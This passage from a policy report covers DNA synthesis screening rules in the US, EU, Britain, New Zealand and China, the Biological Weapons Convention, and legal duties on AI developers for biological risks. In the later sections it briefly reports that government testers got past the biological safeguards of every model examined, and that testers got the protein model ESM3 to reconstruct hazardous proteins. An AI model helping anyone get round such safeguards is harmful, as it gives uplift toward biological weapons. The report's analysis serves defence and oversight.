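NIST already has a set of test sequences to build on. EBRC (2025), commenting on the executive order, reported that evaluators had found the set effective and that industry broadly supported the pass and fail marks. EBRC urged the government to fund NIST and direct it to work with companies.

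If 100 suppliers sought certification and NIST sent each ten test orders a year, the DNA would cost between $70,000 and $210,000 at typical prices. Staff would cost more, but the total would still be small for a federal programme. Without this funding, NIST might verify the software once and never find out how suppliers use it.

Esvelt expects the policy to also create a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions. A shared purchasing system that blocked orders to uncertified suppliers would save many officers from checking suppliers by hand.

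A future president could also change the policy, because Congress has not written it into law. OSTP issued the earlier framework in April 2024, and about a year later a new president ordered its replacement. NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years, which is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but a company deciding whether to invest in screening may wonder how long the rule will last.

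The White House has acknowledged the limits of funding conditions for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. On 20 July 2026, OSTP issued a policy to stop such research under the same executive order. The policy, quoted in Jones Day (2026), says that "additional statutory action is required" to stop it at all American entities. By the same reasoning, rules that cover all DNA sales would also require legislation.

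### Should the list of certified suppliers be public?

Funded buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, and the easiest way to tell them is to publish a list. But a public list also helps an attacker, who can look for companies that aren't on it.

Sentinel Bio, a grant-maker, sets out its goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders. It also wants "strategic ambiguity", meaning that rules and disclosures should leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

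Suppose there are 100 suppliers. Sixty are certified, and 20 of the other 40 also screen. An attacker choosing at random would have a 20% chance of finding a supplier that doesn't screen. With a list of certified suppliers, the attacker could rule those out and would have a 50% chance. If all the uncertified suppliers screened too, the list wouldn't help the attacker. So a list does the most harm when many suppliers are neither certified nor screening, which is likely under a rule that does not cover the private market.

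The list would be hard to keep secret, however, because thousands of purchasing departments need it and certified suppliers will want to advertise. Partial lists already exist. The Johns Hopkins center has published one of suppliers and benchtop manufacturers, and its *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* includes one from California's two public university systems that covers gene suppliers. A public list could also help a drug company with no federal grants choose a careful supplier.

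The best compromise is probably to publish the names of certified suppliers and keep everything else confidential, especially test results, failed applications and the names of suppliers under investigation. NIST could give a supplier time to fix a fault before removing it from the list, so that a sudden removal didn't reveal a weakness. If the fault was dangerous, NIST could require the supplier to hold risky orders until it was fixed.

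If a statute required every company to be certified before selling DNA in the United States, a seller's absence from the list of certified companies would be a sign of illegal trading, and customers and competitors could report it. Foreign suppliers outside the law's reach would still be a gap.

### The two bills in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026 and is working on it with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In the House, Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan are sponsoring H.R. 10197, dated 31 August. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the House bill as narrower than the Senate bill.

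Both bills regulate the DNA trade directly instead of through research grants. S. 3741 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The duty would fall on the seller, so the hypothetical start-up's order would get the same check as the university's. The stated purpose of H.R. 10197 is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). S. 3741 is broader, as it would also order a review of all federal biosecurity powers and a plan to fill the gaps. The executive branch would have to start carrying out that plan under existing law.

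One practical advantage of putting the Commerce Department in charge is that it includes NIST, so the same department would write the rules and run the tests. Congress would fix the duty to screen, but the department could revise technical details, such as the length threshold, without another law. This answers much of the old objection that regulation is too rigid for biotechnology.

S. 3741 would set up a "sandbox" at NIST for trying out biosecurity tools and new approaches to policy. That could improve the screening software, but it wouldn't audit whether a particular company runs its software, investigates the warnings and keeps its records. NTI wants the law to authorise NIST to test and verify screeners, including with sequences designed by AI. Placing test orders with suppliers would be at least as useful, since the 2023 results suggest that some suppliers noticed risky sequences and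 shipped them anyway.

Mondaq's summary of S. 3741 lists no penalties. A mandate would need them, because a supplier with no federal customers has no grants to lose. The fines would have to exceed the gain from cheating, as in the earlier example of two competing suppliers. But a fixed fine high enough to deter a large supplier could ruin a small one over a paperwork error. Congress could link fines to revenue and let the Commerce Department suspend sales by a supplier that repeatedly failed tests.

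NTI thinks each bill has strengths and asks Congress to merge them. It wants the combined law to cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop DNA synthesizers, whether or not the buyer has federal money. If resellers were exempt, a company could buy DNA from a supplier that screens and sell it to customers nobody has checked. Under NTI's proposal, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years.

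Neither bill is close to becoming law. PolicySoup lists H.R. 10197 as before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and in mid-November NTI was still asking the sponsors and committee leaders to reconcile the two bills. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

California has already used its own purchasing power. Its public universities have a list, labelled AB-1963 after a state bill, that steers their purchases much as the federal policy does. A state could go further and regulate sellers, but companies that ship nationwide might then face several definitions of a sequence of concern. Congress could avoid this by setting one national standard, but a weak standard that overrode state law would stop states from setting stronger ones.

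### Who is asking for a mandate

In June 2026 a large group of scientists and executives published an open letter urging Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory in its current session. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and the Nobel laureate David Baker among the signatories.

AI companies' support is easy to explain, because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost. Signatures from AI companies are therefore weaker evidence that the rule is affordable than signatures from suppliers. The signatories also include leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. But these companies may gain from a mandate if they already screen and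 their competitors don't.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the main challenges for American policy, along with gridlock in Congress and the limits of American jurisdiction. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards would help to prevent capture, because competition and free software would protect small firms. Two of the three work for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that has lobbied the White House for stronger screening rules (ARI, 2025), so they are not neutral. Still, their argument holds if small suppliers can meet the standard with free software.

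If NIST verifies free screening tools as promptly as commercial ones, small suppliers will be able to comply cheaply. If the only verified tools are expensive, their makers will be able to charge every supplier that wants federally funded customers, or every supplier in the country if screening becomes mandatory. Hopkins recommends expanding the American third-party screening industry, which would give suppliers more choice but would also create more companies with an interest in keeping the rules complicated. Companies need to help write the tests because they know the technology, but NIST should set the pass mark itself and publish its reasons.

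## Screening rules in other countries and orders that cross borders

Even if a law required every American supplier to screen orders, buyers could still order synthetic DNA from abroad. No country appears to have a screening mandate in force that covers its whole market. The European Union (EU) has proposed one, a bill in New Zealand would allow one, and British ministers are considering one. China leaves screening to its companies.

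| | EU | United Kingdom | New Zealand | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Government guidance, October 2024 | Gene Technology Bill | No national screening rule |
| Who must screen | Anyone who supplies a listed product | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Suppliers and benchtop manufacturers based there, once regulations exist | Nobody; some large firms volunteer |
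| Who checks | National inspectors | No inspector | Presumably a new gene technology regulator | The industry consortium, when a firm joins |
| Penalty for not screening | Fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover | None | None yet | None |
| Status | Not yet law | In use | Stalled before its second reading | No mandate announced |

### The European proposal

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) is a proposed regulation that would apply directly in every EU member state. An annex lists "biotechnology products of concern", and the Commission could update it as the science changes. Sellers could supply a listed product only to someone with a legitimate need for it. A DNA supplier would have to check whether each sequence ordered was on the list.

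For each sale of a listed product, the seller would verify the customer's identity, ask about their employer and the intended use, and record the transaction. A regular customer would need a new check only every five years, unless their orders changed significantly. The seller would have to refuse a suspicious order and report it within 24 hours to a national contact point with links to the police. The seller would keep its records for three years, while NSTM-6, the new American policy, requires eight.

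Unlike NSTM-6, the proposal applies regardless of who funds the buyer. It also covers gifts. A professor who sent a listed gene to a friend at another university would have to make the same checks as a company, but could share it without those checks with a colleague employed by the same university.

Each member state would appoint inspectors with the power to demand records, visit suppliers and place test orders online. A supplier that broke the rules intentionally or negligently could be fined up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

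The invented supplier from earlier sections takes in about $10 million a year, so the 5% limit caps its fine at about $500,000. If inspectors catch a quarter of violators, its expected fine is about $125,000. That is enough to deter it when its competitor screens, because cheating then gains it only $50,000 a year. If its competitor cheats too, complying costs it $260,000, and inspectors would have to catch more than half of violators to deter it. The 5% limit may therefore be too low to change an industry in which most firms cheat.

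Enforcement could also vary between countries, since each member state would set its own penalties and run its own inspections. A careless supplier could set up in the most lenient country and sell across the EU. The Commission could request records and run training exercises, but the proposal gives it no power to fine suppliers.

Benchtop synthesizers would need built-in screening for sequences of concern. The article on these machines doesn't specify who would test the screening or require the machine to block printing of flagged sequences. NSTM-6 is stricter on both points.

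The screening rules in the EU's biotechnology package are in the regulation, which needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. In June 2026 the Council agreed its position on another part of the package, a companion directive on genetically modified microbes and organ processing, according to National Law Review's *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026).

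### Britain's guidance and New Zealand's bill

*UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from Britain's technology department (DSIT), recommends that suppliers verify every customer, screen sequences of 50 nucleotides or more, and keep records for three years. Suppliers that can't resolve their doubts about an order should refuse it and tell the Metropolitan Police, but ignoring the guidance is not an offence.

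British criminal law is much tougher on buyers. Anyone who keeps certain dangerous pathogens, or some kinds of DNA from them, must first notify the Home Office, and can go to prison for up to five years for breaking the rules. Under the guidance, suppliers should ask for proof of that notification before they fill such an order. The proof gives them some official evidence about the customer, though only for orders involving organisms on the official list. Esvelt told the US Senate that American suppliers lack such evidence.

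The government has moved slowly towards making screening mandatory. The department invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to present its cost-benefit study of screening, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). DSIT and RAND Europe have also surveyed suppliers about how they carry out screening. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ministers might amend existing laws to require screening. The report, published in The Star as *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), adds that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has disbanded the technology department. That makes it less clear who will be responsible for the guidance.

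Britain's largest recent announcement on biosecurity is the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (24 October 2026). It promises £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in contributions from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory will start with early detection and medical countermeasures, and the announcement does not regulate DNA sales.

New Zealand looked likely to be the first country to require nucleic acid synthesis screening by law. *New Zealand proposes regulatory requirements for nucleic acid synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the Gene Technology Bill would let the government make regulations requiring suppliers based in New Zealand to check their customers and orders. According to the post, no other country was known to have required this by law. Even if Parliament passed the bill, suppliers would have no duty to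 screen until the government wrote the regulations.

The bill has stalled, mainly over the use of genetically modified organisms outside the laboratory. A parliamentary committee reported back on 10 October 2025, according to *Gene technology regulation*, a page from MBIE, the ministry in charge. RNZ's *Political parties negotiate controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls* (2026) says that most of the roughly 15,000 people who made submissions opposed the bill. One coalition party wanted stronger protections for health and the environment, and another objected to a Māori advisory committee. The opposition Labour Party complained that the bill bundled risky outdoor uses with widely supported medical research.

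The New Zealand Parliament's record for *Thursday, 3 September 2026* (2026) shows that the Leader of the House named three bills for the next sitting week, and the Gene Technology Bill was not among them. Only two weeks of sittings remained before the November election. A new Parliament would have to revive any bill the old one left unfinished.

The European screening rules could get stuck in the same way, because the Biotech Act also rewrites the rules on clinical trials and food safety. Britain could avoid this with a short amendment to an existing law.

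### China's voluntary screeners

About a third of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Two of the biggest companies with links to China, BGI and GenScript, belong to the suppliers' group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Their membership is only modest reassurance, because the consortium's members did poorly in the 2023 order test. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies and experts have also worked with IBBIS on shared standards.

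According to ChinaTalk, a few sections of China's Biosecurity Law could plausibly support a screening requirement, and customer checks would be easier there than in most countries because the state already verifies the identity of most of its population. That would help more with domestic buyers than with foreign ones, and knowing who a customer is does not show that they have a good reason to order a gene.

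### Why a national rule stops at the border

A government can't inspect a supplier abroad without the other government's consent. Suppose the EU adopts its proposal, and a buyer in Paris with no legitimate need orders a listed gene from a supplier in a country with no screening rule. The buyer would break EU law by bringing the gene in, and the supplier would break it by selling on the EU market without checking the customer. But French inspectors couldn't examine the supplier's records, and they would struggle to collect a fine.

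French inspectors could still place test orders, because they can buy from a foreign website as easily as anyone else can. If the supplier failed the test, France could warn its universities, ask the supplier's government to act or try to block the company's sales. Test orders may be the most useful form of inspection for cross-border trade.

Customs checks are less promising. A tube of DNA is tiny, and an officer would have to sequence the contents to identify them. Governments could require a screening certificate with each parcel, but a smuggler could leave the parcel undeclared. Import rules also burden honest laboratories. BioTech New Zealand, an industry body, supports the Gene Technology Bill as a whole but wants its restrictions on importing and using synthetic DNA removed.

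Foreign competition also makes it harder to keep domestic rules strict. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* warns that when screening is uneven, even suppliers who recognise its value can have less incentive to invest in it.

### Using a large market as leverage

A large country can influence foreign suppliers by making screening a condition of selling to its customers. Hopkins argues that American conditions could spread screening worldwide through economic incentives, without a treaty. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that American rules would in effect set the standard for Chinese companies that want American customers.

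This depends on how much a supplier sells in the large market and on whether the condition covers its other orders. Take a foreign supplier that earns $5 on each order before the cost of screening and can't raise its prices. If it has to screen only its American orders, it will do so at $2 an order, but its other customers remain unchecked. If it has to screen every order worldwide, it will comply only if

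5s > c

where s is the American share of its orders and c is the cost of screening one order in dollars. At $2 an order, American customers would have to place more than 40% of its orders. At 20 cents, more than 4% would be enough. Cheaper screening therefore gives a large market much more influence over suppliers elsewhere.

Neither version reaches a supplier with no American customers, and NSTM-6 has less leverage than a market-wide law would. A supplier could also set up a separate company for American sales.

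### Export controls, standards and free tools

The Australia Group is a voluntary arrangement in which 42 countries and the EU coordinate their export controls on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons. Its lists cover dangerous pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment, including some automated machines that can make DNA longer than 1,500 nucleotides in one run. A company that wants to export a listed item needs a licence from its government, which can refuse if it distrusts the buyer.

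China and Russia don't belong to the group, so a buyer refused by one country may find a seller in another. The control also doesn't cover machines that make only shorter DNA. A licence controls who receives a machine but not what they make with it, which is what determines the danger. Export controls work best when the machine also screens the DNA it is asked to make, as NSTM-6 requires of new machines.

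An international standard could make different national rules easier to follow. In its guidance, DSIT welcomes ISO 20688-2, a 2024 standard on DNA synthesis from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a customer writes them into a contract. If several governments accepted the same certificate, a supplier would need one audit instead of several. The governments would still have to agree on which sequences are dangerous and who tests suppliers after certification.

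Poorer countries may need help more than pressure. Hovde and colleagues list three free screening tools: the Common Mechanism, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano. Richer countries could also pay for a regional centre to review flagged orders and receive reports for several countries.

### Screening on the US-China agenda

ChinaTalk argues that the United States and China should discuss DNA screening in their talks on AI. Screening is a narrow request that places almost no burden on AI developers, because DNA suppliers do the work. It may be especially useful in China, where AI companies release many open-weight models. China's leaders also do not want another pandemic to start in their country.

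ChinaTalk distinguishes DNA screening from arms control. A country that screens DNA orders makes itself safer even if its rival does nothing, so each government could act first and let the other watch, without waiting for a treaty. In arms control, a country that gives up weapons is worse off if its rival secretly keeps them, so each side wants proof that the other has complied.

This argument is strongest for orders from domestic customers. China benefits less from screening the DNA its companies ship overseas, because an attack using that DNA would probably begin abroad, and other countries care most about those shipments. An agreement would therefore need to cover exports explicitly. The two governments could check compliance by placing test orders with each other's suppliers and sharing the results privately.

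The United States would face several obstacles in asking China for a screening mandate, including that it has not adopted one itself. Each side suspects the other's military research, and either side's detailed list of dangerous sequences could reveal what its scientists know. American drug companies might object if Chinese suppliers had to report the companies' orders to Chinese police. The United States has also restricted exports to several BGI subsidiaries, which makes its offer of market access less convincing.

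Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks. The next exchange was due by November. Neither government appears to have announced a commitment on DNA screening or any other biological safeguard.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

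The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to make, acquire or keep biological weapons. Article IV obliges each member to prohibit and prevent these activities on its territory. Britain did this with its Biological Weapons Act 1974, under which an offender can go to prison for life. The convention doesn't mention DNA suppliers, which did not exist when diplomats wrote it. A government could reasonably treat screening DNA orders as part of its duty to prevent these activities, but it would be hard to prove that a country without screening had broken the treaty.

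United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 also requires states to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from getting weapons of mass destruction. It too leaves governments a lot of freedom in how they do this.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, whereas states in the Chemical Weapons Convention declare certain chemicals to an international organisation and let it inspect their sites. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory when the biological treaty was negotiated, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them, partly because they saw little military use for biological weapons. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

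Biology is also harder to inspect than chemistry. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so whether the work is legal often depends on its purpose. A laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and grow more from a single vial. Suppose inspectors visited 10,000 laboratories, five of which were making weapons. If they detected half of those five and wrongly suspected 1% of the rest, they would find two or three weapons laboratories and raise about 100 false alarms, each of which could cause a diplomatic dispute.

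Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose American commercial and defence secrets. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group on strengthening it, whose topics include verification. The group decides by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. In December 2024 it failed to agree even on a modest package to provide scientific advice and help poorer members.

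President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. AI might help inspectors compare trade records, publications and satellite images, but they would still need permission to enter a suspicious laboratory. The convention's members are due to hold their next full review of it by 2027.

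## Legal duties on developers of AI models

DNA screening limits what an attacker can buy. Safeguards on AI models act earlier, by limiting what an attacker can learn or design. Developers introduced these safeguards voluntarily, and in most of the world they remain voluntary. The EU now requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California requires developers to publish their plans for doing so. Legislators wrote these laws with chatbots in mind, so the laws barely cover biological design tools.

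### How developers limit biological help

A developer can start by removing dangerous material from the data a model learns from. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the organisation supplied lists of dangerous biological topics for this purpose, and that these lists went into the design of several leading models. The developer can then train the model to refuse certain requests, and run separate filters that check questions and answers.

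Staff can also investigate suspicious users. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The same question can come from a terrorist or a vaccine researcher, so a filter can fail by helping the terrorist or by turning away the researcher. A test that counted only refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused to discuss viruses at all, so the benchmark in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests both whether models refuse dangerous questions and whether they answer legitimate ones.

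Managed access can avoid this problem by unblocking sensitive topics for scientists whose identity and employer the developer has checked. Axios reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and other research abilities of its most capable model from general users. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access, according to the announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. A convincing false identity can get past a developer's checks, as it can a DNA supplier's.

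The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes such safeguards as measures that developers have committed to researching, using and sharing. But a company can revise its own commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework lets it adjust its restrictions if a competitor releases a model without equivalent protections, according to *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Both companies are in much the same position as the DNA supplier that loses customers because it screens orders and its competitors don't.

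### What the EU and American states require

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". By default, this category includes any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The detail on biological weapons is in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign it agree to always examine four risks, one of which is that the model helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act another way.

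The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The listed causes include expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon.

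The definition leaves out information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer doesn't have to count a fact from a textbook. In effect, this writes the idea of uplift into law. But a model that assembles hundreds of public facts into a workable plan gives far more help than any one fact, and a developer could argue that the plan contained nothing new.

In California, an AI developer breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety plan or misleads the public about a catastrophic risk. The state does not set how safe a model has to be, so a developer could publish a weak plan, follow it and stay within the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for most incident reports.

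| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same large developers as in California | Six companies that signed |
| Biological content | Assess and reduce serious risks; the code names biological weapons | Publish a plan that covers expert-level help with biological weapons | Publish a similar plan | Monitor models for biosecurity threats |
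| Incident reports | To the AI Office | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | No duty to tell the government |
| Who checks | AI Office | State attorney general | New state office and attorney general | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |

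For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million for each violation, which is 0.005% of that revenue. The California law relies more on embarrassment, since journalists and investors can compare what a company published with what it did.

### Promises and bills in Washington

The Belfer Center finds that the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI and biosecurity as of August 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

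Under the White House's AI accord with industry leaders, each company monitors its models for threats in areas that include biosecurity, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor then assesses it and a board committee receives the results. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method, so one company's audit could be much easier than another's. The companies plan to meet to set standards. The accord's text, printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that turning these steps into law "may make sense" later.

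Several members of Congress want to go further. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to test for abilities that could assist with biological and other weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could release it if the government missed its deadline.

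Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Large developers would have to test their models and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

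The American AI Security Act would generally bar a model's release until the NSA has examined it, whereas Anthropic's draft would allow release unless the government can prove a danger. Proving a biological danger would be hard, because a laboratory trial of uplift would probably finish after the model was out of date. A 30-day review is also too short for such a trial, so the NSA would have to rely on written tests and expert judgement.

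California, New York and Illinois have frontier-model laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A single national standard would be simpler for developers, but it would leave the public worse off if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for frontier-model rules in both parties but warns that a Democratic Congress and a Republican president may not agree on what to pass.

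### What government testers add

Governments also test models themselves, mainly through Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently, CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Government reviewers' advantage in biology is access to classified information. A company's scientists can check whether a model's answer matches the published literature, but they may not know which methods worked in past weapons programmes, or which problems held those programmes up, because governments keep much of that secret. An official who knows can recognise when a model has solved one of those problems. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, argues that private testing organisations can't replace government reviews because they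 lack the capacity and the security clearances.

American and British testers get access to unreleased models mainly with developers' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the American government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says this arrangement does not authorise mandatory licensing. CBS News reports that the White House finished the detailed framework in August but has kept it secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or name the models reviewed. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has a legal power to examine models.

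The British institute has published more on biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time experts needed to defeat the biological safeguards rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This suggests that developers can make misuse a lot harder even if they can't prevent it. Seven hours is still not long for a determined expert, though a novice might never get past the safeguards.

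In November 2024 the American and British institutes also published the results of a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biology. The American centre has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The centre has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the president's attention will bring the centre more money.

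The centre's partnership with Scale AI has produced a benchmark for chemistry rather than biology. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which usually answered even when they identified that the answer could be misused. Contrary to Scale's expectations, models didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. The questions remain private so that developers can't train their models to pass.

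Biological tests need the same secrecy, because a detailed report could show an attacker which model to use and what to ask. A government could still publish which models it had tested, when, and whether each had passed.

### Biological design tools

Most makers of biological design tools are universities, and few of them report any safeguards. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% of them, about 38, have documented safeguards. Epoch AI found safeguards in 95% of the leading chatbot-type models in its database, but in only 1.4% of the rest. Of all the models, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment.

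Epoch AI took these figures from published papers, which it searched largely with language models. Its staff checked by hand every safeguard they counted, so the true number of safeguards is more likely to be higher than lower. Many of the tools may also be harmless enough not to need safeguards. Chan and colleagues cite a more worrying survey of biological tools, which found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how freely its makers released it.

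The new laws mostly miss these tools because the laws' computing thresholds are too high. The biological models for which Epoch AI has estimates took between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations to train, so the largest reached about a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Narrow tools are also not general-purpose models, and the EU's Act exempts models whose sole purpose is scientific research.

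President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. A low threshold covers more tools but does little to identify the dangerous ones, since Epoch AI finds that progress in biological AI depends more on good data than on computing power.

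Safeguards for chatbots don't transfer well to protein models. A chatbot can refuse a request because the request is in words, but a protein model receives a sequence or a shape, which doesn't show the user's purpose. Chan and colleagues conclude that most of the protection has to come from outside the model, by controlling who uses it and checking what it produces.

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) rates proposals by likely impact and feasibility. Its seven priorities include filters on inputs and outputs, and techniques that remove dangerous information from a model. However, removal can be incomplete. Chan and colleagues report that testers often got the protein model ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins, even though its developers had removed sensitive sequences from its training data.

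A filter works only while the developer hosts the tool. In Epoch AI's database, 3.8% of the models are available only through an online programming interface (API). A university group that posts its code and moves on to the next project may have nobody to run a service or vet users. Public funding could pay for a shared host that did both. The government could then require grant recipients to use this host for the few tools that tests showed to be dangerous, much as NSTM-6 attaches grant conditions to DNA purchases.

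### Access to dangerous data

If data matters more than computing power, controlling the most dangerous data may be more effective than regulating every tool. Allison Berke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes sorting biological data into tiers like those for government secrets, according to the Belfer Center. Most data would stay open, and controls would tighten as the potential for harm increased. Government agencies would begin with their own data and voluntary partners. Congress would later extend the rules to private organisations, and diplomats would seek matching rules abroad.

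Controls on data would work best on new data, because nobody can recall copies of what is already public. Linked public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan hold huge numbers of viral sequences. But governments will pay for many of the experiments that measure how genetic changes affect a virus, and they could decide who gets the results before anyone publishes them. RAND's Steph Guerra, who also favours tiered controls, told Axios that she wanted large new projects to produce data for curing diseases.

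Tiered access to data would hinder research most in an epidemic, when researchers need data within hours from people they don't know. The system would need an emergency procedure and would have to approve scientists in poorer countries as readily as those at famous universities. Otherwise, the scientists closest to an outbreak might be unable to study it.

A related bill in Congress would require federal cybersecurity officials to protect systems that hold genetic data, according to The Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). This would help prevent theft of the data, but it would not determine which scientists should have access to it.

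### The dispute over open weights

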